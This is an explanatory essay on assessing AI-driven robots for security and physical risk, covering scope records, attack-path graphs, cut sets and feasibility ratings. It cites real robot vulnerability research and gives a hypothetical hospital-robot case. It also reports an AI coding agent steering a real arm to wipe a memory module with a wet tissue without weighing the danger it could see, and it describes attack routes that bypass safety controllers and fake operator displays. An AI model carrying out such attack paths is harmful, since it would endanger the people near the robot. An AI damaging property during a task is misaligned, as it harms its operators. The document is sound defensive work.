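# Security assessment of AI-driven robots: from testing software to reviewing physical risk in deployment

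## Why a list of software flaws does not settle whether a robot is safe to deploy

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a learned model to help decide what to do, and acts on the physical world. Most are robots, such as factory arms, four-legged inspection robots, delivery carts and humanoids. Before a hospital or warehouse uses one near people, someone has to decide whether it may run there and on what conditions. Security specialists usually help with that decision by attacking the robot's radios, networks, software and cloud services and listing the flaws they find.

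Physical risk reviewers also need the list of software flaws, but they must work out what an attacker who exploits those flaws could make this robot do, at this site, to the people near it. That depends on facts a software tester may never look at, such as the weight of the arm and whether the emergency stop still works when an attacker controls the main computer.

### From sensor to motor

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to fetch a cup of water. Cameras and depth sensors measure the room, and encoders measure the angle of each joint. Perception software turns those measurements into a description of the scene, including the positions of tables and people. A planner breaks the request into steps (go to the table, grasp the cup, come back), and a component called the policy picks the next small movement based on the plan and the current view. A motion controller then calculates the joint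 angles and speeds needed for that movement. Power electronics called motor drives turn the controller's commands into electric current. The arm moves, the sensors register the changed scene, and the loop repeats.

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots built around large AI models, divides the machine in much this way and adds two parts that a visitor would not notice. The first is middleware, the software that passes messages between the other parts. It is commonly ROS 2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System) running over a messaging standard named DDS. The second is the supporting infrastructure outside the robot's body, which consists of communication channels, cloud services, software suppliers and often a phone app that the owner uses to give orders.

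The learned model can sit in more than one part of a robot's control system. A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, usually does the planning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, so it acts as both planner and policy. The model need not be a robotics product. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), researchers had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, control a real arm with one camera on the wrist and another overhead. One of the five tasks was to wipe a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, though the instruction called it only an object. The danger was visible only in the scene, and the agent did not base its judgement of safety on the camera images. The researchers ran each task once, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a robot can do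 damage by following an ordinary instruction, even when nobody has broken into anything and a list of software flaws could be empty.

An attacker may also bypass the AI model. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, outlines how an unauthorised program could join the middleware, publish a speed command and push a motor past its safe range. The attack does not involve the planner, so even a well-trained planner would not prevent it.

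Gong and colleagues write the last link of the chain, in slightly simplified form, as x′ = E(x, c). The hardware E takes the robot's present state x and a motor command c and produces a new state x′. The outcome depends on both x and c, but someone who inspects only the software sees only c. A command that has little effect on a robot standing still may topple the same robot in mid-stride.

### What a penetration test delivers

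In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Each weakness, called a vulnerability, is a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets someone do something the owner never meant to allow. A common goal is root access, which means full control of a computer's operating system. The testers then write a report that lists each vulnerability with evidence that it can be exploited, a severity rating and a proposed fix. When a flaw affects a product that other people own, it may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

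IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) gives a typical tally of software flaws. Testers working with an AI agent found 38 vulnerabilities in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot: 16 critical, 14 high, 6 medium and 2 low. A manufacturer can and should fix these in order of severity, but a buyer cannot tell from the counts whether the lawnmower is safe to run in a park when school lets out.

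The severity ratings usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. NIST, the US standards agency, describes CVSS on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page as a measure of severity and "not a measure of risk".

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm such as a moving arm or a heavy load overhead, from harm, which is the injury or damage itself. Safety traditionally concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate acts, although Feng and colleagues point out that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. They also note that safety and security failures often have the same result. If somebody fools a laser distance sensor and the robot hits a pedestrian, the event is both a security and a safety incident.

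### The same flaw on two machines

Suppose a company builds the same network module into a robot vacuum cleaner and a powered arm, and the module accepts movement commands from anyone on the local network without a password. A tester would report nearly the same flaw in both products, and the two base scores would be similar. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the Base part of a CVSS score covers the qualities of a flaw that stay constant across users' circumstances. A separate Environmental part covers local conditions, but someone has to know those conditions and fill it in.

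An attacker who takes over the vacuum cleaner controls a 3 kg machine that moves at 0.3 metres per second. It can bump an ankle or stop in a dark hallway. Taking over the arm lets the attacker swing 8 kg of metal at 1.5 metres per second, at head height, over a bench where someone is working. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so the vacuum cleaner carries about 0.14 joules and the arm 9, more than sixty times as much.

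How dangerous a robot arm or a vacuum cleaner is depends partly on where it is used. Suppose the arm is in a cage whose door switch cuts the motor power through its own wiring, and the vacuum cleaner is in a care home, on a landing at the top of the stairs, where residents pass with walking frames. The vacuum cleaner may well now be the more dangerous of the two, even though the code and base scores have not changed.

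### What safety analysis leaves out

Safety engineers have dealt with moving machinery for decades, but they fill only part of the gap because they don't usually consider attackers. They list the hazards, estimate how often each would hurt somebody and how badly, and add protective measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Feng and colleagues describe functional safety, the oldest branch of this work, as the prevention of harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Engineers also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam. The method has a good record against the events it covers.

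Suppose a robot has a dangerous fault once in ten years, and a person is within reach of its arm 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in a thousand years. But an attacker who can trigger the fault and see through the robot's camera can wait until someone is within reach, so neither the ten-year figure nor the 1% applies.

Redundancy has the same weakness. If two independent sensors each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 100 million. But if both report over the same network, an intruder there may be able to silence them together.

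The danger of a signal delay in a legged robot depends partly on when it occurs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an attacker who delays signals by 200 milliseconds just as a leg passes from swinging to bearing weight. The foot can then miss its foothold and the robot can lose its balance. A delay of the same length at a random time would often fall at a less critical point in the stride.

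According to the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, industrial safety standards rested on the idea that if engineers can map an arm's path, they can bound its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. A robot that picks its movements with a learned model has no fixed path to map, so this second assumption can fail even without an attacker.

A real hazard list shows how a risk assessment can overlook an attack. Universal Robots makes collaborative arms, which work beside people without a fence. The company that installs one, the integrator, must assess the risks of the whole installation, set the safety limits and protect them with a password. IOActive's *exploiting industrial collaborative robots*, a technical post from August 2017, reproduces part of the manufacturer's list of hazards for integrators to consider. Alongside bruises and bone fractures, the list includes "mistakes"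 that result from unauthorised changes to the safety settings. The word "mistakes" suggests a careless colleague rather than an attacker.

The IOActive researcher instead attacked over the network, which bypassed the password-protected menu. He chained six vulnerabilities, starting with services that did not check who was sending commands, and gained enough control to change the safety limits and disable the emergency inputs. He built the demonstration on the manufacturer's simulator, running control software from the real robot, so it is strong evidence about the software but weaker evidence about how hard a real arm would hit someone. IOActive had reported the flaws in January, and the manufacturer had not yet patched them by the time of the post.

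### How the question grew

Earlier the same year, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) had published a broader survey, *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, which reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in products from six companies, including SoftBank's NAO and Pepper humanoids and robot arms from Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics. Most of the robots they evaluated sent data without adequate protection, and most let people install software or use other critical functions without proper permission. Some key services required no password.

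Because robots are expensive and hard to ship, Cerrudo and Apa did not have every robot in hand and mainly tested software they could easily obtain, such as phone apps, operating systems, firmware (the software built into the device) and control programs. They wrote that their testing was "not even a deep, extensive security audit", so their count of 50 flaws looks like a minimum. Their chapter on consequences describes how hacked robots could start kitchen fires or poison food, but the real accidents it cites, such as a shopping-centre security robot knocking down a toddler, were not caused by attackers. The accidents show that robots can hurt people, and the software tests show that strangers can get into robots, but Cerrudo and Apa did not trace a particular flaw in a particular robot all the way to an injury.

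In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (May 2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues sorted attacks by the physical requirement that each one breaks. By their account, a working industrial robot must be accurate, which means that it reads its sensors correctly and moves within an acceptable error. It must be safe, so that operators get true information and can trigger emergency procedures that work. It must also keep its integrity, which here means that faulty control logic should not wreck the robot itself, rather than the usual computer security meaning of unaltered data.

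| Class of attack | What the attacker alters | Requirements it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Settings that govern how each joint follows its target | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
| Alteration of the state the user perceives | What the operator's screen shows | Safety |
| Robot state alteration | The real operating mode or motor state, unknown to the operator | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
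| Production logic tampering | The program for the task | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
| Calibration tampering | Stored data for correcting joint measurements | Accuracy, safety, integrity |

Four of the five attack classes can break everything, so the scheme does not separate attacks very sharply. Still, unlike a list of coding errors, it requires the analyst to state what happens to the robot or to the person beside it.

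The team, from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, tried the scheme on an ABB IRB140, a six-axis arm that carries up to 6 kg. The arm stood in a cage with its standard controller and its teach pendant, a handheld unit with a screen, a joystick and an emergency stop that an operator uses to program the arm. The installation cost about $75,000. The arm ran fixed programs and had no learned model, but an AI-driven arm also needs a controller and motor drives, so the work is relevant to those parts of any robot.

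The team assumed an attacker who could reach the controller's network services but had no valid password. Weak authentication let the team in, and they could then take over both the controller and the pendant because neither checked new software for a signature. ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated all of them.

The effects the team then produced varied widely. To reduce the robot's accuracy, they weakened the position control of one joint and told the arm to move in a straight line. It strayed by less than 2 mm, which a bystander would never notice but is enough to ruin some workpieces. To undermine safety, they changed the pendant's display to show manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who believed the display might step within reach of the arm, though nobody did so in the experiment. An operator who noticed in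 time could still have hit a hard-wired emergency stop, but Quarta and colleagues doubt that a person would react fast enough to a sudden movement.

The researchers never ran the integrity attack on the arm, because they could not afford to break the robot and had safety rules to follow. Instead, they prepared settings that should make the arm collapse on itself and showed them to a technician who normally operates it. The technician confirmed that the effect would be destructive. For YuMi, ABB's collaborative robot, they had only the software, and inferred from it that an attacker could switch the operating mode without touching a physical key. Largely the same set of flaws therefore led to a measured deviation, a false display with nobody in front of it, and two predictions. A reader who saw only a list of the flaws could not tell these outcomes apart.

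Quarta and colleagues also found that none of the industrial robot standards of the time explicitly included hostile control in risk assessment. Fewer than half of the 20 robotics specialists who answered the team's survey thought an attack on an industrial robot was realistic, though such a small sample is only weak evidence. Standards have since changed, and Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI as a sign that the two fields are converging.

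The 2018 study *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Threats on Robotic Platforms* went further in considering physical consequences. Its researchers interfered with the link between a PeopleBot, a wheeled research robot, and its operator's computer, both in simulation and on the real machine. They listed possible consequences, including collisions with people, and rated the threats with a NIST template that combines likelihood and impact. Moderate likelihood and high impact gave a moderate risk. That rating is little help in judging attacks that the researchers themselves thought very likely to allow damage or injury. It also does not take into account the robot's speed or who shares the corridor with it.

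The most systematic procedure of those years came from the Spanish company Alias Robotics and the University of Twente. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) divides a robot into four layers: physical, network, firmware and application. It sets out 34 criteria across these layers, each with an objective, a reason and a method. For example, a tester looks for exposed ports, checks whether the robot's internal network requires authentication, verifies that updates carry a valid signature, and tries default passwords. Testing the internal network was an advance, since many manufacturers secured the outside connection but left the traffic between the robot's own parts open. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), the paper behind the 38 findings in consumer robots, still cites the framework, and IOActive reports that those robots had the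 same classes of flaw as the ones from 2017.

In the framework's first layer, "physical" refers to access to the hardware, such as through an unlocked cover or a reachable socket, not to what the robot does to its surroundings. One criterion comes close to covering those effects. The tester disables or modifies a critical component, such as a proximity sensor, and checks that the robot stops. But the framework has no step for measuring how far or how fast a compromised robot moves, or for estimating what a blow from it would do to a person. This omission is reasonable because Mayoral Vilches and colleagues set out to assess security, but a decision about deployment also requires this work, which is the harder half of the assessment.

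### The steps of a physical risk review

Reviewers begin by naming the robot, the connected systems they will include, the site, and the decision someone has to make. They trace paths from each entry point, meaning a place where an outsider can first influence the system, to something the robot does or stops doing, including paths through the learned model. On each path, they look for limits that would prevent a hostile command from harming a person, and check whether the same attacker could remove those limits. They estimate the harm that movements an attacker could still cause might do to the people present, and test what they can without endangering anyone. They record every claim as observed, inferred or missing, so that nobody mistakes a technician's forecast for a measurement. The person responsible then decides whether the robot may run at that site, and under what conditions.

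## Naming the system, the site and the decision

Suppose a hospital wants a robot with a wheeled base and one arm to carry water and linen to patients on a ground-floor ward. A reviewer who starts testing right away will soon face questions that tests can't answer. Does the vendor's phone app count as part of the robot? Will there be visitors on the ward? Is the hospital deciding on a two-week trial with a technician present, or on leaving the robot to work alone? Two careful reviewers who guess differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same robot, and the hospital won't be able to see why.

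The reviewer begins by writing a one- or two-page scope record that defines the system under review, meaning the robot and the apps, cloud services, networks, people and site conditions that the review includes. Most of the information comes from the manufacturer's manual, a network diagram, the installer's risk assessment and a walk round the ward with someone who works there. The reviewer should take version numbers from the robot itself, since its software may have been updated after the hospital ordered it.

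### The scope record

The entries below are for the imaginary hospital robot.

| Item | What the reviewer writes down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Exact model, hardware revision, firmware version | A flaw may exist in one version only |
| Learned model | Name, version, where it runs, whether it produces plans or movements | A new version may react differently to the same scene |
| Connected services | Phone app, vendor's cloud, update server, remote support | Each can carry commands to the robot |
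| Operators | Two trained nurses per shift; a vendor technician who logs in remotely | They can start, stop or reconfigure the robot |
| People present | Patients in bed or on walking frames; visitors from 2 to 8 pm | Some of them cannot step out of the way |
| Site | Vinyl floor, wet after cleaning; stairwell 12 metres away; one fire door | The robot could slip, fall or block the exit |
| Tools and loads | Water jugs and linen up to 2 kg; no hot drinks | The arm could drop or swing them |
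| Attacker | A visitor on the guest Wi-Fi with no password and no tools | The starting position determines which paths are open |
| Decision | Whether the robot may work unsupervised for three months; the head of facilities decides by 1 March | A riskier decision needs better evidence |

A vague attacker entry undermines the findings that depend on it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, which states the attacker's access, knowledge and goals. A visitor on the guest Wi-Fi and a former technician whose account still works start with different access and knowledge. The hospital may worry about both, but the reviewer has to keep their results separate.

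The decision needs a named owner with the power to refuse. A robot may involve a model developer, a hardware manufacturer and an installer, each of which can claim that the others are responsible. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* makes the organisation that deploys the robot responsible for the decision. That organisation must understand the integrated product well enough to decide whether its risks are acceptable.

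The reviewer also needs a rule for when to stop adding details to the scope record. *Item Definition*, a glossary entry from itemis, a company that works on vehicle security analysis, gives a good one, which is to include a detail if it could change an asset, a threat, an attack path or a rating. By that test, the record should include the stairwell but not the robot's colour. Skipping this step leads to the problem the entry warns about, that "measured against a blurry item, every analysis is 'complete'". If the hospital cannot supply a detail, such as the version of a model that runs in the vendor's cloud, the reviewer keeps the line and writes "unknown".

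### Who can refuse a command

The reviewer also has to find the decision boundary, which is the point where a proposed action becomes a command the machine will carry out, together with whoever or whatever can refuse it there. (In machine learning, the term has an unrelated meaning, the line between two classes of data.) The manual rarely marks this point, so the reviewer follows one command from start to finish and asks at each stage who or what can refuse it.

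A nurse types "take water to bed 4" into the app. The vendor's cloud can reject the request if the nurse's account has no rights over this robot. The planner can reject the task, although a language model may reject one wording and accept another. The policy turns the plan into small movements and cannot reject any of them. The motion controller rejects joint angles that the arm cannot reach. A separate safety controller stops the motors when a laser scanner detects somebody too close. The motor drives then limit the current but otherwise execute every command they receive. In this robot, the decision boundary for movement is at the safety controller, whose only information about nearby people comes from the scanner.

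An attacker who enters through the middleware bypasses the cloud and the planner, so for each path the reviewer counts only the checks between the attacker's entry point and the motors.

Gao and colleagues call the power to modify, reject or replace an action intervention authority. It extends beyond the decision boundary, because a person may hold it after the robot has started to move. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey with the same main title, treats detecting danger, having the means to intervene and having the authority to act as separate requirements. For example, a guard watching a monitor may see the arm swing towards a patient but have no stop button, while the patient may be able to reach the button but not know that patients are allowed to press it.

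Attackers can also take this authority. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. One let anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. If a scope record listed "operator can take over" for this robot, that entry would stop being true during such an attack, when the hospital or army would need to take over.

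### Approval, fixed limits and direct control

Some robots wait for a person to approve each task. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposed design for governing robots while they run, distinguishes five modes of human authority. The system can require a person's approval before every action or only before actions that look risky, or it can let a person interrupt at any time, take direct control, or inspect what happened afterwards. Only approval lets a person refuse an action before the robot moves. An arm travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in the half second a person might need to react, so a stop button gives limited protection even when an attentive nurse is holding it.

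A nurse who approves "take water to bed 4" agrees to the task without seeing the many small movements the robot will make to carry it out. No human checks whether any of those movements is wrong or hostile.

In another design, the model acts freely within fixed limits. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for two gates. A decision gate can stop an unsuitable plan before the robot begins, and an action gate can change or block low-level commands before they reach the motors. Each gate works as intended only if every command has to pass through it.

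*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, illustrates such a gate's calculation with a warehouse robot. The robot estimates a clear distance d ahead, with an uncertainty ε, and needs a distance s to stop from its present speed. The gate should refuse to let it continue at that speed if d − ε < s. For example, if the robot estimates 1.2 metres of clear aisle, give or take 0.4, it can rely on only 0.8 metres. If it needs 1 metre to stop, the gate refuses, even if the model is confident.

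An attacker who can raise d or lower ε can make the same gate approve an action. The reviewer therefore records where the gate gets its information and who can change its settings. The check can also fail without an attacker. In an example from Stanford Law School, the model and the safety layer both rely on a camera view that a pallet blocks, so the safety layer may confirm the model's mistake.

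The model can also write motor commands directly. No separate software then checks those commands, and an instruction in the model's prompt to behave safely does not provide such a check. Anyone who controls what the model sees or hears may control the arm, and only hardware such as a current limit or a hard-wired emergency stop can still limit or stop its movement. Because a learned model can sit in several parts of the control system, a buyer cannot tell from its name which design they are getting.

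One robot can combine these designs. The hospital's robot might wait for a nurse's approval during the day and take commands from a technician's laptop in maintenance mode, so the reviewer has to trace a command through each mode. For work near people, fixed limits deserve the most attention because they can still hold when an attacker has fooled both the model and the nurse, provided the attacker cannot access them too.

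### How established methods draw the boundary

Under IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), part 3-2 of the IEC 62443 series, factory engineers start by defining the system under consideration, which is all the assets that a complete automation solution needs, including network equipment. They mark its perimeter and access points, then divide it into zones (groups of assets with common security requirements) and conduits (groups of communication channels that connect the zones). Safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through external networks go into separate zones. The process ends with the asset owner's approval.

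On the ward, this method would put the emergency stop circuit, the robot's Wi-Fi and the technician's laptop in different zones, and any channel from the laptop to the stop circuit would be easy to see on the drawing. The method is less reliable for cloud services. IEC defines an external network as one that connects to the system without being part of it, so a hospital could classify the vendor's cloud as external, list the connection as an access point and never ask how the vendor checks who owns which robot.

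Car engineers start with a function. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains that an "item" under this standard is a component or set of components that performs a function at the level of the whole vehicle. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) uses a headlamp system as its example and notes that the item's boundary can include interfaces to things outside the car.

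*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists four parts of an item definition: the boundary, the functions, a preliminary architecture and the assumptions. People reviewing robots should also write down their assumptions. If they record that "the vendor's cloud checks that an account owns the robot", for example, someone else can ask the vendor for proof. But a car maker analyses a vehicle type before anyone knows where a particular car will be driven, whereas the hospital is assessing one robot on one ward.

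Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applies this idea to AI in general. She argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risk without first choosing one, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She asks for a separate assessment of each intended use, with categories for the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm or attack can arrive, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets.

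Khlaaf's list leaves out stairs and wet floors because she generalised from cars to all AI systems, including chatbots. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* brings the physical site back with a "site envelope", which adds workflow, network quality and the limits of the learned model to the usual conditions of space and lighting. A delivery robot can be well inside its map but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded. Both approaches are proposals, and Ando acknowledges that there is no large-scale evidence that his predicts failures.

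A security reviewer has to treat an operational design domain with some caution, because it describes only where the robot is supposed to be. If the hospital's domain is specified as "ground floor, no stairs" and only a map in the robot's software enforces it, an attacker who replaces the map or controls the wheels directly can drive the robot to the stairwell. The scope record should therefore include every place the robot could physically reach, including places outside the domain.

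### Leaving out the cloud

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his DJI robot vacuum communicated, so that he could steer it with a games controller. DJI's servers gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. A reviewer who tested only the ports and radios of one of those vacuums in a laboratory could have missed the problem.

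Shark vacuums had a similar weakness. According to Tom's Hardware, a researcher found that anyone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could run commands on others in the same Amazon cloud region, because the cloud did not restrict each certificate to its own device. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he tested this on two vacuums he had bought and recorded the flaw as patched on 20 July 2026. The fix was entirely on the manufacturer's side, so owners did not have to install anything.

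A well-guarded ward network may not protect the hospital if the robot opens a connection to the vendor and accepts what comes back. The hospital usually cannot test the vendor's cloud, and should not try without permission. The cloud still belongs in the scope, with a note that nobody has tested it and a question for the vendor.

### Carrying a result to another robot

The opposite mistake is to define the system too broadly. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) points out that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect its other robots. A buyer who writes only "Unitree G1" in the scope record fails to distinguish between the two models.

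The system's version matters as much as its name. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (Xakep, 2026) gives the affected range as hardware revision V1.0 with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026), the public entry for one of the flaws, covers firmware "through 1.5.2", which, read literally, includes versions older than 1.4.5. Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, so a reviewer assessing a robot with this firmware has no successful attack or confirmed fix to cite.

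A security finding on one robot sometimes applies to others. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records an earlier flaw across the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, because their firmware comes from a common codebase. This is a good reason to expect the same entry point on each robot, but not to reuse the same harm estimate, because a humanoid that loses its balance falls from a greater height than a robot dog.

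### When the scope expires

New firmware, a new learned model or an edited prompt can invalidate any result about how the robot responds to an attack. A heavier gripper changes the harm estimate even if the software stays the same. If the hospital moves the robot upstairs or opens the ward to children, different people are at risk in different ways. A newly published attack may let the visitor on the guest Wi-Fi do what previously required a technician's account. And if the hospital goes from a supervised trial to unsupervised work, it is making a decision that the old review did not assess.

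Stanford Law School recommends regression testing, renewed validation and a documented decision after each material change. This advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how much of the old evidence a hospital can keep. Gao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because it is unclear which safety guarantees need fresh validation after a change to the policy, model or hardware. For now, the reviewer can list beside each result the scope record entries it depends on, and withdraw the result when one of them changes.

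A change to a vendor's cloud service can affect a robot's security without leaving a trace on the robot. Before July 2026, any account holder could get the secret key of somebody else's G1 EDU from Unitree's cloud. Unitree then added an ownership check, which made one of Laflamme's attacks harder without any change to the robots themselves. A vendor could also loosen such a check without it showing on the robot. The hospital should therefore ask for notice of cloud changes in its contract, and the reviewer should put an expiry date on the scope record even if nothing on the ward seems likely to change.

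## Tracing paths from radios, networks and cloud services to the motors

Once the scope record is finished, the reviewer looks for every way an attacker could get from a radio, a network or a cloud account to the motors. An attack usually takes several steps. An attacker might learn the Wi-Fi password through a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth setup, use it to join the ward's network, and send the wheels a speed command from there. The flaws in such a path may each look minor, and an owner who fixes only the one with the highest severity score may leave another path to the motors open.

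### Drawing the graph

The reviewer draws each component as a point, called a node, and adds an arrow from A to B wherever someone who controls A could command B. The reviewer labels each arrow with a precondition, something that must be true for that step to work, such as an unchanged factory password. Preconditions let other people check the arrows, which would otherwise be only suspicions.

A simplified graph of the hospital's robot has six nodes: the guest Wi-Fi, the Bluetooth service that first connects the robot to a network, the vendor's cloud, the ward network, the robot's main computer and its motion controller. The flaws below are hypothetical, but researchers have found similar ones in real robots.

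| From | To | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Guest Wi-Fi | Ward network | The hospital's router passes traffic between them |
| Bluetooth setup | Ward network | The setup service gives out the Wi-Fi password |
| Bluetooth setup | Main computer | The setup service runs text from strangers as commands |
| Vendor's cloud | Main computer | The cloud does not check who owns the robot |
| Ward network | Main computer | The maintenance login still has its factory password |
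| Ward network | Motion controller | The middleware accepts speed commands from any device |
| Main computer | Motion controller | None, because the robot needs this link to work |

A network diagram is a useful start, but it shows where data can travel, not which machines can command others. Two computers may share a cable although neither can command the other, and the vendor's cloud may command a robot from another continent. People can also be nodes in an attack path. When Quarta and colleagues made an operator's screen falsely show that the motors were off, the remaining step towards an injury was a person's decision to walk up to the arm. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that a model of attack paths must include physical interactions as well as network connections.

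### Counting routes and cutting them

The reviewer now lists the six routes from the starting positions to the motion controller. A visitor on the guest Wi-Fi has two, both through the ward network. From there, one goes straight to the motion controller and the other goes through the main computer. Someone within Bluetooth range has the same two routes from the ward network, plus a shorter one through the main computer alone. Someone with an ordinary account on the vendor's cloud has one route.

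A cut set is a group of arrows whose removal blocks every route. On paper, the smallest cut set for this robot has two arrows, the ones that end at the motion controller. One arrow can't be enough, because the route from the cloud and the visitor's shortest route have no arrow in common. (A theorem in graph theory guarantees that the two numbers always match: the smallest cut has as many arrows as the largest possible collection of routes that share none.)

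But removing the arrow from the main computer to the motion controller would disable the robot. If that arrow stays, the smallest cut set has four arrows. Two of them run to the main computer, one from the cloud and one from the Bluetooth service. The other four routes all pass through the ward network, so the hospital can block either the two ways into that network or the two ways out of it towards the robot. Blocking the ways out protects the robot better because it still works if an attacker gets onto the network by a way the reviewer missed, such as an unused socket behind a bed. Blocking the way in from the guest Wi-Fi is quicker because the hospital runs its own router.

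A single repair can remove more than one arrow. If the vendor updates the Bluetooth service to reject unauthorized users, both of its arrows disappear. The Bluetooth update, an ownership check in the cloud, and a barrier between the guest Wi-Fi and the ward network would together cut all six routes. The table shows the effect of two of these repairs, each made alone.

| Starting position | Routes now | After a barrier around the guest Wi-Fi | After the Bluetooth update instead |
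|---|---|---|---|
| Guest Wi-Fi | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bluetooth range | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cloud account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The Bluetooth update leaves fewer routes open, but only the barrier stops the attacker described in the hospital's scope record, a visitor on the guest Wi-Fi. That visitor probably also has a phone with Bluetooth and is standing a few metres from the robot, so the reviewer should treat both starting positions as available to one person. The number of open routes doesn't measure risk, because an attacker needs only one, and a robot with one easy route may be in more danger than a robot with five hard ones.

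Listing routes by hand becomes impractical for larger systems. Ten stages with two options at each give 1,024 routes. Software can instead mark every node the attacker can reach and calculate the smallest cut directly. It can also weight each arrow by the burden of blocking it, including side effects, and find the set of repairs with the lowest total weight. Feng and colleagues warn that encryption and authentication can add delay to a control loop, which can be dangerous in a moving robot. The hospital should therefore account for possible delay before requiring a password on every speed command.

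### Attack trees and feasibility ratings

In the graph, control of one node is enough for the next step, but some goals have two requirements. To hit a patient with the arm, an attacker has to both get a command to the motion controller and bypass the safety controller.

An attack tree can represent this. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the reviewer splits it into smaller goals until each is simple enough to check. The attacker needs to achieve only one of the goals under an OR branch, but all of those under an AND branch. For the ward robot, the six routes would go under an OR branch called "a hostile command reaches the motion controller". That branch and "the safety controller fails to stop the arm" would both sit under an AND branch. The hospital can defeat the attack by preventing either one, but to prevent the first it has to block all six routes.

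A cut set in a path graph is a set of arrows whose removal prevents an accident. Safety engineers use the term differently in fault trees, which are similar diagrams for accidental failures. There, it means a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident.

The reviewer also has to judge which routes an attacker could realistically use. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle cybersecurity standard, car engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. In one common method, they score the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment an attack requires, and how hard it is to get access to the target. A higher total means a harder attack and so a lower feasibility rating.

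A simple rule is to rate a path with several steps by its hardest step, and to use the rating of the easiest path when the attacker can choose between paths. This probably overstates the danger from a long path with many moderately hard steps, but for a robot near patients, overstating the danger is better than understating it.

Each rating needs a date because it can change suddenly even if the robot doesn't. Breaking into the Bluetooth service might deserve a "low" while an attacker would need weeks to reverse-engineer it. Once a researcher publishes working exploit code, a visitor with a laptop may need only minutes, and the rating should rise to "high".

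### When one weakness opens several steps

It is tempting to go further and give each step a probability. Say a reviewer guesses that each of three steps has a one in ten chance of success. Multiplying gives one in a thousand, which sounds reassuring. But the multiplication is only valid if the steps are independent. The general formula is

P(1, 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

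If all three steps depend on the same secret key, an attacker who has the key for step 1 also has it for steps 2 and 3. The calculation becomes 0.1 × 1 × 1, or one in ten, a hundred times the first estimate.

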